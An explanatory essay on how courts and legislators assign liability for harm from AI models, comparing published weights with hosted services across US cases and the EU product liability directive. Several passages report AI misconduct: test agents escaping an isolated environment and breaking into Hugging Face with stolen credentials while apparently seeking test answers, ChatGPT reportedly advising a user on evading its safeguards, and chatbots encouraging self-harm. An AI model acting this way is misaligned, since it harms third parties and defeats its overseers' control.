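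Makers of component parts have a related defence. In *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012), California's highest court held that companies that made valves and pumps for warships were not liable for the death of a man exposed to asbestos from other companies' parts. The court doubted that manufacturers could insure against the "unknowable risks and hazards" in every product somebody might combine with theirs. Ramakrishnan thinks this concern may be even stronger for AI models, because they have many more uses than a valve.

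But the rule protects the maker of a part that isn't defective, and the court did not rule out liability where the defendant's own product contributed substantially to the harm. The asbestos came from other companies' products, whereas in the attack on the hospital the model itself found the flaw and wrote the code. The component defence fits better when something added later is at fault. If a clinic connected a good model to a database that mixed up its patients' allergies, the developer could reasonably say that its part had worked.

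A California law in force since January 2026 prevents defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes a legal nonprofit's use of this law in a case about a developer's own agents. Because the law covers anyone who "modified" a system, it applies to the hobbyist who publishes an altered copy as well as to the original developer. But each of them could still blame a human criminal, so the law would do little for the hospital.

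### Terms that the victim never accepted

Developers typically publish weights with a licence, and almost every open-source licence denies any warranty or liability. The reasoning, according to a programmer on the blog Hansen Partnership, is that people who get code for free can't expect its author to owe them anything and have to fix it themselves if it breaks.

That may be a fair bargain between a developer and someone who downloads its model, but the patient in the ambulance never agreed to it, and a contract does not ordinarily take away the rights of someone who isn't a party to it. Choi (2025), in *Tainted Source Code*, finds that even when people did accept the terms, courts have deferred to software licences mainly where the loss was purely economic. A disclaimer is therefore most useful against claims for lost business, such as from a start-up whose customers left because a free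 model gave them nonsense, and least useful when a bereaved family sues over a death.

Some licences also forbid certain uses, such as cyberattacks. The developer could sue the criminal for breaking this term, though that would probably achieve little. In the family's case, the developer might present the ban as a precaution, but the family's lawyers could present it as proof that the developer had foreseen the attack.

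### Is a free model a gift?

A developer might be protected from liability because it gave the model away, even if the licence doesn't protect it. Choi's 2026 essay traces this supposed immunity to the old immunity for charities, under which a patient injured by a charitable hospital could not recover damages from it. Most American states gave up that rule during the twentieth century. Choi accepts that donating a model may be generous and very useful, but thinks neither fact outweighs the ordinary reasons for requiring care.

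The earlier article compares code to donated food and blood. At common law, acting out of charity does not reduce a person's liability for giving away tainted food. Legislatures later gave donors partial protection. The federal Good Samaritan food law of 1996, for example, generally protects people who donate apparently wholesome food in good faith, unless they are grossly negligent or mean to do harm. Choi proposes a similar framework for those who donate code and for the "code banks" that distribute it. Applied to AI, this framework could make a website that hosts weights responsible for some checks, much as a food bank is.

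This is a minority position. Choi cites a review of the legal literature that found no article endorsing the inclusion of open-source developers in a software liability scheme. The White House's 2023 cybersecurity strategy, which favoured holding software vendors liable for careless security, also excluded open-source developers whose components end up in commercial products. The usual reason is that volunteers would stop contributing. That worry is serious for someone who maintains a small program unpaid, but much less so for a company that spent hundreds of millions of dollars training a model and expects to gain from publishing it.

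Choi's reasoning also answers only one of the company's arguments. Even if generosity is no defence, the family must still prove that publishing the model was careless and that it led to the death, and the judge may rule that the company owed them no duty.

### Applications, knowledge and control

In a 2024 post that Ramakrishnan cites, the computer scientist Andrew Ng argues instead that liability should arise from specific applications designed to meet customers' needs, not from the base models they are built on. This makes good sense for the badly trained diagnostician. The university knew that doctors would rely on its version and could test it on real cases before anyone used it. The original developer may never have thought about rare diseases.

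Limiting liability to applications works less well for the attack on the hospital, where the criminal used the published weights directly, with no application or business in between. Under that rule, the family could sue only the criminal. A developer could also avoid liability by publishing a bare model and leaving the applications to others.

A more flexible view is that responsibility should follow control. *Responsibility follows control* (dri.es, 2026), by the founder of Drupal, free software for building websites, applies this view to AI. The developer controls training, testing and the decision to release. A repository such as Hugging Face controls its security checks and what it tells people about a model's origin. Whoever builds a product decides which data and tools the model can use and when a person must approve its actions. Users control whether they deliberately misuse it. On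 this view, several of them may share responsibility for the same harm. The founder argues that the Drupal project, similarly, is not to blame when someone uses the software to run a fraudulent website, but is responsible for how it handles reports of security flaws.

The principle that responsibility follows control could lead to opposite results for published weights. If a court asks who could have stopped the criminal on the day of the attack, the developer is not responsible because it gave up control, which would reward release. If the court treats publication itself as an exercise of control, the developer is responsible for that decision. The essay on dri.es takes the second approach and holds developers responsible for release decisions. It warns that publishing a model capable of catastrophe could be the last moment when anyone had meaningful control over it.

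Liability should depend on knowledge as well as control, because every developer that publishes weights controls the decision to do so, including the many whose models never hurt anyone. Courts should probably ask what the developer knew, or would have learned from reasonable tests, when it published the weights. They already ask much the same question in negligence cases, which is one reason to doubt that they need a new principle for open models.

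### The cases so far

The nearest thing to a ruling on distributed weights is about copyright. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, in London. Getty dropped a key part of its case during the trial because it had no evidence that Stability had trained the model in the UK (Tobitt, 2025). *Getty Images v Stability AI* (Adde, 2026) summarises the remaining claim, which was about importing the finished model into the UK and distributing it there.

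In November 2025 the High Court rejected this claim too. According to Simkins' *Secondary ruling in Getty's UK showdown with Stability AI* (2025), the judge accepted that a model could be an "article" under the copyright statute despite being intangible, but found that Stability's model was not an "infringing copy" because its weights had never stored any of Getty's pictures. An American lawyer might cite the point about intangible articles to argue that weights are a product, though a British copyright statute is weak authority in an American injury case. Getty obtained permission to appeal and, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, was due to take the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026.

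A pending American lawsuit concerns injury much more directly. Three Tennessee teenagers sued Elon Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI, in 2026, alleging that someone had used its models to turn their photographs into child sexual abuse material. In July they added Stability AI as a defendant. Michigan Public (2026) quotes their allegation that the application on the perpetrator's phone "relied on Stability AI's image-producing tools", and notes that users can remove restrictions from Stability's models much more easily because the weights are open. The plaintiffs, now five, allege negligence and defective design, among other things, according to WHYY's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*.

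Stability will probably argue that the maker of the application and the man who used it are responsible. The plaintiffs will also have to show how the application accessed the models, since a developer can offer the same model both as a download and through an API.

The plaintiffs say that SpaceXAI, whose image models are proprietary, failed to share enough information about an alleged perpetrator with the authorities. That accusation makes sense only against a company that had such information. Their complaint against Stability is about how it prepared its models for the public. In a statement published by Lieff Cabraser, one of the firms bringing the case, a lawyer for the plaintiffs accuses Stability of "stripping out stronger safety restrictions to drive model adoption". If the plaintiffs can prove this, they will have evidence of carelessness and of a commercial motive for distributing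 the models.

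## When is a developer liable for a service it runs?

The dead patient's family would have far more evidence to show a jury if the criminal had used a hosted service than if he had downloaded the model. The company would have served him for weeks and kept a record of what he typed. It might have flagged some of it, and it could have closed his account.

So far, people have mostly sued over hosted models. By September 2026, OpenAI alone faced more than 50 lawsuits over harm to consumers (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). Far more people presumably use ChatGPT than downloaded models, so this doesn't prove that hosting attracts liability. But conversation logs make such cases easier to bring, because families can quote them in their complaints.

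A developer's control over accounts also lets a court act before harm happens. In April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account locked after his ex-girlfriend said he would go back to ChatGPT to plan threats against her (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). The same order would not stop him from using a model on his own computer.

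### Chatbots and teenagers

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. She alleged that Character.AI had designed its app to manipulate users like him, with characters that passed for real people and even lovers. The judge ruled that the chatbot was a product, but only for claims about defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. A company that hosts a chatbot usually builds the app as well as the model, so this ruling exposes it to claims that a company publishing only a model's weights might escape.

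The judge also let Garcia rely on an old internal warning. Google decided in 2021 not to launch the model, allegedly after employees worried that users would read too much into what it wrote. The judge thought this could support an inference that Google knew Character.AI was distributing a defective product. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that the judge couldn't consider, that early in the case, what Google had since done about the problem.

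Garcia's case ended before trial, when the companies agreed to settle in January 2026. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case, as JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) explains. The companies also agreed in principle to settle several other families' suits. Other claimants can therefore use Garcia's case mainly for one trial judge's reasoning.

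In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son and instructed him in self-harm. He had started using it as a study aid seven months earlier, according to the law firm Tyson & Mendes. The parents claim strict products liability, arguing that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect.

OpenAI replied that it had tested GPT-4o, the model Adam used, for its effects on users' mental health, and that the model had passed. Proof of careful testing is a direct defense against a negligence claim but a weaker one against the Raines' strict liability claim. OpenAI also alleged that Adam was already mentally ill, which is an argument about causation.

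The California courts have grouped the Raines' case with others against OpenAI before a single court in San Francisco. The February 2026 order covered twelve cases, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), and lawyers have filed more since. None appears to have reached a verdict.

### Promises of safety

Nine states have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June 2026 and eight others on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly allege that the company told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were harmful. The states say ChatGPT has promoted violence and suicide, given dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions. They cite whistleblowers to argue that OpenAI should have known. They also accuse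 it of collecting children's data without proper consent.

A state suing over a misleading promise generally doesn't have to prove that the promise caused a particular death, so these suits avoid the hardest part of the Raines' case. A company risks such a suit because of what it tells consumers, and only indirectly because it hosts the model. A developer that advertised a downloadable model as safe for children could face the same claim. But companies that publish weights mostly address programmers, who expect fewer promises.

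### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and shot herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, but she had opened another, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

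Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which relays earlier press reports, says that OpenAI flagged the first account because its user had described scenarios involving gun violence. Staff debated telling the police and decided against it. After the shooting, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a letter saying he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not told the police.

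Survivors of the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting, bereaved families and the province of British Columbia are suing OpenAI for negligence in a federal court in California. Some plaintiffs allege that OpenAI knew the shooter was planning an attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026)). In September OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the cases so that they could go ahead in British Columbia instead, arguing that local judges and jurors are best placed to assess questions of local law and policy (Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026)).

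In a further motion, which became public in December, OpenAI denies that it has the same "special duty to warn" as a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. California's highest court created the therapist's duty in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), after a patient told a university therapist that he meant to kill a young woman, and then killed her. A chatbot company differs greatly from a therapist, who knows the patient, has training in judging threats, and sees far fewer people. But OpenAI's staff read the messages and thought them serious enough to discuss calling the police. The judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, does not appear to have ruled on either motion yet.

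On 3 December she refused to keep the ChatGPT logs entirely secret, allowing only narrow redactions such as instructions for making weapons. Both sides are relying on the logs. Bot Mutiny reports that, by OpenAI's count, ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The magazine *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT also advised Van Rootselaar on getting round its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction.

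The 1,800 refusals are evidence that the safeguards often worked. They may also help the plaintiffs, who can ask why the user was still a customer after triggering so many. If she had used a downloaded model, its developer would have had no record of refusals for either side to use as evidence.

The plaintiffs also allege that updates OpenAI made in autumn 2025 gave Van Rootselaar easier access to violent material. OpenAI answers that she disliked the new version, said she would use another company's model, and cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90%. A developer that hosts its model makes a new decision with every update, and claimants can challenge each one, whereas a developer that publishes weights may have only the original release to defend. European product law also ties a maker's liability to its continuing control over a product.

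### Does monitoring create a duty to warn?

The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs are making two kinds of claim, and monitoring affects them differently. One is that ChatGPT's answers made the attack more likely. If they did, OpenAI would ordinarily owe the general duty of care even if no one was reading the conversations. What its staff knew would help show whether it was careless.

The other claim is that OpenAI learned of a danger and didn't warn anyone. Courts don't usually require people to protect strangers from other people's crimes, so the plaintiffs need an exception like the one for therapists. Monitoring matters much more to this claim, because a company can't warn the police about messages it never noticed.

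A second shooting case shows why this could discourage monitoring. A woman suing over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI replied that it had no duty to warn and couldn't have known what he planned. The argument that it couldn't have known is much harder to make in the Tumbler Ridge case, where OpenAI had flagged the account. If courts accepted that argument in Florida but held the company liable for Tumbler Ridge, a cautious lawyer might advise developers to look at fewer conversations.

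The earlier invented example gives a rough idea of the incentive. Under negligence, the developer's expected liability from hosting was $1.8 million, with a 0.1% chance of an attack and a 20% chance that a court would find it careless. Suppose the developer stops reviewing suspicious accounts, and the chance of an attack rises to 0.2%. If courts blame only developers that knew of the danger, the chance that a court finds it careless might fall to 5%. Its expected liability would then drop to $0.9 million, even though an attack is twice as likely.

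But failing to monitor may itself be negligent. If courts took that view and the chance of a negligence finding rose to 50%, the expected cost of not monitoring would be $9 million.

The law professor Catherine Sharkey (2024) concludes in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that AI developers can't test a model before launch, write up the results and then ignore what happens when people use it. A manufacturer's duties continue after it sells a product. Under an American Law Institute rule, a seller may have to warn of a substantial risk that it "knows or reasonably should know" about, so ignorance is no defence if reasonable attention would have revealed the risk. Courts have required drug makers, for instance, to test their products adequately and to warn of dangers that emerge after sale.

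This helps a good deal with dangers in the model itself, such as a tendency to encourage teenagers' suicidal thoughts, but less with dangerous customers. A drug maker must study its drug and warn those who use or prescribe it, but nobody expects it to find out which patients plan to poison someone. A claimant would also have to prove what better monitoring would have found and that acting on it would have prevented the harm. Many people write about shootings for thrillers, so a company that reported everyone who wrote about them would overwhelm the police and expose many innocent users.

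A liability test based on what a developer should know could also favour release. A developer that publishes weights can read reports of misuse and issue a warning, but it can't reasonably know what a stranger types into a private copy.

Strict liability handles this particular problem better than negligence does. If the developer must pay for traced harm regardless of what it knew, monitoring that prevents attacks saves it money. In the example, giving up monitoring would raise the expected bill from $9 million to $18 million, provided the developer kept its logs and victims could still trace attacks. But what the developer knew could still increase the damages it owes. Punitive damages remain possible under strict liability, and Ramakrishnan adds that evidence of blameworthy conduct tends to produce larger awards for pain and suffering. Legislators could help under either rule by setting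 a minimum level of monitoring and specifying when a company must report a threat.

### Models that only the developer uses

A developer can also cause harm with a model it has not offered to anyone. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models in what it believed was an isolated environment. The models, running as agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction), reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts many published models. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw. Hugging Face said the agents seemed to be looking for the test answers and had accessed five customer datasets.

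Products liability probably wouldn't help Hugging Face, because it covers harm from products that someone sells or distributes, and OpenAI hadn't sold or distributed these models. Negligence doesn't require a sale or distribution. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that keeps a model to itself but uses it to sell things on internet message boards. The model encourages a man's psychotic delusions about his brother, and the man attacks his brother. The brother can't sue under products liability, but he can sue the developer for carelessly creating a foreseeable risk.

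Hugging Face would have an easier case than the hospital in some ways. OpenAI has admitted that its models carried out the attack, so Hugging Face wouldn't need to trace it. No human criminal came between OpenAI and the harm, and California law would stop OpenAI from defending itself by blaming the AI system's autonomy. Hugging Face would still have to prove that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI has since introduced more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and extra monitoring, but courts generally don't let claimants use later improvements as proof of earlier negligence.

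Much of Hugging Face's loss may also be purely financial, such as the cost of investigating and repairing its systems, which would weaken a negligence claim. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts extend the duty of care to economic injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. He would also let a claimant reach a jury without further proof of carelessness if the model did something closely resembling a crime, which would seem to include breaking into another company's servers. A court might not adopt either proposal.

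On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He also asked the court to treat OpenAI's conduct as a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares. He alleges that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI ignored warning signs and misled the public about safety. He claims the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Iowa's October suit also includes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests agents.

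Bonta wants court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices and surrender any profits from them. He is also seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents to investigators, according to the complaint. If a court counted each incident as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total about $400,000, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. A court might instead count violations another way, such as by the number of people misled. The orders probably matter more, because they could work like regulation and reduce the risk of another break-in without a new victim having to sue first.

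Bonta also alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of those 80 or more incidents. If so, harm from internal use may also be hard to trace, even though the developer has excellent records. The victim of an escaped agent may see only an unexplained intrusion and never learn whose model caused it unless the developer tells them.

### Would liability for release keep models indoors?

Suppose legislators made developers strictly liable for harm from any model they host for customers or publish. In the invented example, hosting would cost the developer $9 million in expected damages. If the developer kept the model for its own research, it would owe nothing under the new rule, even if the model might escape. It would still face negligence claims, but only from victims who could identify the developer and prove it was careless.

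Few companies would give up selling access to a valuable model to avoid a $9 million bill. They could more easily delay access, because a developer can keep selling its previous model while it uses the new one to write code and do research. The rule would therefore be more likely to postpone public access than to prevent it. Developers already hold models back for other reasons. Anthropic, for example, withheld one from the public because it considered the model too dangerous.

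Delaying public access to a dangerous model would keep it away from criminals, at least for a while. It could also increase the internal use of powerful models, where outsiders can't observe them. Ramakrishnan notes that many people in the industry expect some of the gravest risks to come from internal use, including AI agents subverting the automated research they are carrying out.

Lawmakers who want stricter liability could avoid this side effect by applying it whenever a developer runs a model, even for its own purposes. Enterprise liability would cover those uses if lawmakers counted research and testing as part of the developer's business. OpenAI would then owe Hugging Face damages for the break-in regardless of how well it had built the test environment.

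## How has software law treated copies, services and free code?

Companies were choosing between distributing copies of a program and running it as a service long before large AI models existed. Liability probably had little effect on that choice, because American software makers rarely paid for defects either way. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, a 2025 blog post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes software as enjoying "a miraculous existence" and warns that AI may end it. The European Union is already ending it by statute, with new product liability rules that cover all software, including hosted AI models, but exempt free code supplied outside any business.

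### Why American software makers rarely paid

Licences have protected software makers from liability to many of their customers. In *M. A. Mortenson v. Timberline Software* (2000), a construction company used a program to work out a bid, and a bug made the bid about $1.95 million too low. Washington State's highest court enforced a limit in the licence that came with the program, which capped the company's damages at the price it had paid for the program.

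People who never accepted a licence have to sue in tort, where courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss. Because bad software has mostly caused people to lose money and time, this reluctance defeats many of the claims that a licence doesn't block.

Someone who was physically hurt could get past both obstacles, but to use products liability they also had to persuade a court that code is a product rather than a service or information. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms they had picked using an encyclopedia. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, though it suggested in passing that software might be one if it fails to do what it was designed for.

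Software makers escaped liability largely because of the kind of harm their programs usually caused. A model that can shut down a hospital can cause a different kind of harm, so the defences that protected software makers would protect its developer much less.

### Apps as products

Smartphone apps have made the question of whether code is a product more pressing. Sanchez (2026), in *Are Apps Products?*, finds that trial courts answer it inconsistently because they lack guiding authority. The Missouri Court of Appeals is one of the few appeals courts to have considered the question, in *Rochelle Ameer vs. Lyft, Inc* (2025).

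According to the lawsuit, two minors set up a Lyft account in September 2020 with a false name, a false email address and anonymous payment. They used it to request a driver in St. Louis, and one of them shot him dead during an attempted carjacking. The driver's mother argued that the app was defective because it did not verify passengers' identities. In other states, Lyft had allegedly asked anonymous payers for identification.

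The trial judge dismissed the case, but the appeals court revived it. The court held that a ride-hailing app is a product if it is similar enough to a tangible one, and that a product claim requires that a defect in the app itself, not the company's services or business model, caused the death. It decided only that the mother's allegations would support a claim if true. Its opinion lists six earlier rulings on ride-hailing apps, of which three treated the app as a product and three did not, with courts in both California and Florida on each side.

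Judge John Torbitzky accepted the test but thought the mother's claim did not meet it. In his view, she was complaining about how Lyft ran its business, because the app was never meant to verify passengers' identities. He would find a defect only where an app performed an intended function badly, not where it lacked a function it was never meant to have. He agreed with his colleagues that she could sue for negligence.

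An AI company could use Torbitzky's argument. If the hospital's attacker had opened a hosted account under a false name and the family claimed that the missing identity check was a design defect, the company could reply that it was a business decision. Publishing weights also looks more like part of the business model than a defect, so a court that followed the Missouri test would probably leave it to negligence law.

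A federal court handling claims that social media harmed teenagers has tried to simplify the question of what counts as a product by considering each function of an app separately, Sanchez explains. Under this approach, a chatbot's age check might be a product even if the text the chatbot generates is not. The judge in Garcia's case against Character.AI made a similar distinction.

Claimants can avoid the question by suing for negligence. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. The jury awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had set a $375 million penalty against Meta. Meta has appealed the Los Angeles verdict and said it would appeal the New Mexico one, according to ABC News'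 *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame for social* (2026).

In August, Meta agreed to pay about $17 billion and strengthen its protections for children to settle claims by 47 states (PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial over teen* (2026)). The deal came during a federal trial of claims by 29 of those states and averted one of the highest-profile tests of these allegations so far (Jones' *Meta reaches $16.68 billion settlement over social media harms to children* (2026)). It left the legal questions open, but its size gives other software companies a reason to take such claims seriously.

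### Did liability move software online?

Over the past 25 years or so, software makers have moved much of their business from boxed copies to online services. There seems to be little evidence that they did so to escape liability, a motive that might lead AI developers to do the same.

Selling software as a service may have helped companies avoid the implied promises of quality that American sales law attaches to goods. Courts have generally treated boxed software as goods but have been less willing to treat online services that way. However, sellers of boxed software could already disclaim those promises in the licence. Hosting brought new legal risks, because hackers can steal the customer data a company stores, and a fault on its servers can stop thousands of businesses working at once.

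Commercial reasons explain the move to services well enough. A subscription brings in money every month, a program that runs on the seller's computers is hard to pirate, and the seller can fix a bug for everyone at once. Adobe replaced boxed versions of Photoshop with subscriptions in 2013, but customers still installed the program on their own machines. This suggests Adobe cared more about how it was paid than about where the program ran.

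The Foundation for American Innovation says that ride-hailing companies designed their business partly to limit liability. But they presumably did this mainly by treating drivers as independent contractors, which doesn't depend on where the software runs.

We can't learn much about AI from this history, however. Software makers chose between two arrangements that both carried little liability, so they had no strong legal reason to prefer either. An AI developer that expects to pay heavily under one arrangement might choose differently.

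### The protection for online hosts

American law has favoured online services that host other people's content. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. The victim of a libellous letter can sue the newspaper that printed it, but usually can't sue a website that hosts the same words.

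Congress passed Section 230 in response to two cases about early online forums. In 1991 a federal court ruled that CompuServe was not liable for a libel on its service, because it had not reviewed the material. In 1995 a New York court treated Prodigy as a publisher, partly because it screened its users' messages. A company was therefore safer if it didn't review what appeared on its service. Section 230 removed this penalty for monitoring. The Tumbler Ridge cases could create a similar one for AI companies.

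Section 230's protection depends on who provided the content, so a developer does not qualify just by hosting a model. The developer would have to persuade a court that someone else provided the information in the model's answers. This could work when a chatbot quotes a web page, but it will be hard when the model composes the answer itself. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that Section 230 would not protect AI-generated text.

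A German court has reached a similar conclusion under different law. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, had falsely connected two Munich publishers to scams. The court temporarily barred Google from repeating the claims. It treated the summaries as Google's own content because the pages they linked to did not make those connections. Glyn Moody describes the ruling on Techdirt's *liability* page.

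A developer that publishes weights would also struggle to claim immunity under Section 230, because it trained the weights itself. A site that hosts models uploaded by other people probably has a stronger case.

Courts are also narrowing Section 230's protection. The plaintiffs in the Los Angeles case avoided it by suing over design features, such as autoplay and endless scrolling, rather than the posts themselves. Meta asked the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that the woman was addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms (Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). The judge denied Meta's post-trial motions in June.

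In August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of the western United States, ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Mike Masnick argues on Techdirt's *section 230* page that the ruling removed the most valuable part of the law, the chance to have a weak case dismissed as early as possible. Even if an AI company qualified for the protection, it would now gain less from it.

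### Europe's rules for all software

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product whether the maker supplies it on a device, through the cloud or as a service, a question American courts have not settled. The manufacturer is liable for a defect without proof of fault, and a company that provides an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

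A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, or the loss of personal data. The patient's family could therefore sue over the attack on the hospital, but the hospital could not. A licence can't limit what an injured person recovers, so a disclaimer like the one in the Timberline case would not help the developer.

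The family might still fail to prove a defect. Courts consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product, including some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. But the directive's recitals, the explanatory notes that precede its rules, link foreseeable use to lawful behaviour, and extortion is unlawful. A criminal's involvement doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability if the product was defective, but the recitals' example is a hacker who exploits a weakness in the product. The hospital's attacker used the product to break into something else, and it worked as he wanted. The rules are a much better fit for a case in which a chatbot encourages a teenager to harm himself.

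### Which free models are exempt?

The directive plainly covers a hosted model if a company sells access to it. It does not apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies "outside the course of a commercial activity". Software that is given away can still be covered, because a company can put a product on the market free of charge, for instance as part of a sponsoring campaign. Software also counts as commercial if users provide personal data in exchange for it, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Non-profit organisations are in principle exempt unless they supply the software commercially.

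A company that publishes weights to attract customers to its cloud business would struggle to claim the exemption, though the directive doesn't mention that strategy. Its licence might be a separate obstacle. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) explains that the licence for Meta's Llama 3.2 shuts out companies with more than 700 million monthly users and forbids certain uses, and that Meta has not disclosed the training data. The directive describes open-source software as having openly shared source code that anyone may freely use, change and pass on, and Llama may not meet that description.

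A volunteer who publishes weights as a hobby should not be liable under the directive, even if his licence forbids cyberattacks and his model is therefore not strictly open source. The directive treats a product as on the market only if it is supplied through a commercial activity, and uploading a model to an open repository is not in itself a commercial activity.

A company might also argue that weights are not software, because a file of numbers does nothing until somebody runs it. The directive excludes information, including "the mere source code of software", and mentions AI systems but not weights. The argument seems weak for a model that anyone can run with standard tools. It would be weaker still if someone built the weights into a product, because the directive's definition of a component includes intangible items.

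Suppose a firm builds a model into software for clinics, and a defect in the model injures a patient. The patient can sue the firm. The patient can also sue the model's supplier if it was a company acting commercially, whether it provided the model through an API or as free weights, but not if the supplier was a volunteer. If both the firm and the company are liable, the patient can recover the full amount from either. The company has a defence if it proves that the defect was due to the design of the firm's product. A firm that has paid the patient can seek a contribution from another liable company but not from a volunteer, so using a volunteer's model may cost the firm more.

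### Who pays when somebody alters the model?

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then markets it counts as its manufacturer. Other EU or national safety rules may define a substantial modification. If they don't, a modification is substantial when it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or increases the risk.

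A start-up that retrained a company's free weights as a diagnostic tool and sold the tool would probably count as a manufacturer. It would be liable for defects unless it proved that the harm came from a part it had not changed. The same would be true if the weights had come from a volunteer. A hobbyist who shared an altered copy for no commercial purpose would not become a manufacturer, and neither would the criminal, who marketed nothing.

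A developer that hosts its model has less chance of passing this liability on. If a customer fine-tunes the model on the developer's service, the developer has consented to the change, which puts the change within its control. The developer then can't escape liability by showing that the defect arose later.

The directive's concept of consent is hard to apply to published weights, because an open licence gives people permission to modify the model. Read literally, the directive could make a company liable for defects that strangers introduce into weights it published commercially, though a court would probably hesitate to go that far. Under the recitals, a maker does not consent to others connecting things to its product merely by making this technically possible, but the recitals contain no such statement about modifying the product.

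The fallback definition could also favour careless developers. A careful developer will predict in its risk assessment that some users will remove the model's refusals. Removing them might then not count as a substantial modification, and the original developer would remain the only manufacturer. A developer that had failed to predict the change could try to blame whoever modified the model. Courts could limit this advantage when they decide whether the original model was defective, because they have to consider foreseeable use then too.

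### Defects that appear after launch

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software within its control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer that can still supply updates counts as having control.

Suppose that six months after a medical chatbot's launch, researchers discover a trick that makes it recommend fatal doses. A company that hosts the model stays liable if it doesn't fix the flaw. A company that published the weights arguably still has some control, because it can post a corrected version. But the recitals excuse a maker when the product's owner fails to install an update, so posting the correction may be enough to protect the company, even though dangerous copies remain in use. A volunteer who published the weights is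 not liable even if he never posts a correction.

The defence that nobody could have discovered the defect works in a similar way. Courts judge it by the most advanced knowledge available while the product was within the maker's control. A developer must therefore keep up with new research for as long as it hosts a model. If its control over published weights ends at release, only what scientists knew by then may count. The rule sensibly makes companies look after products they can still fix, but it also gives them a reason to give up control. That reason is weaker for defects that already existed at release, such as refusals that are too easy to remove.

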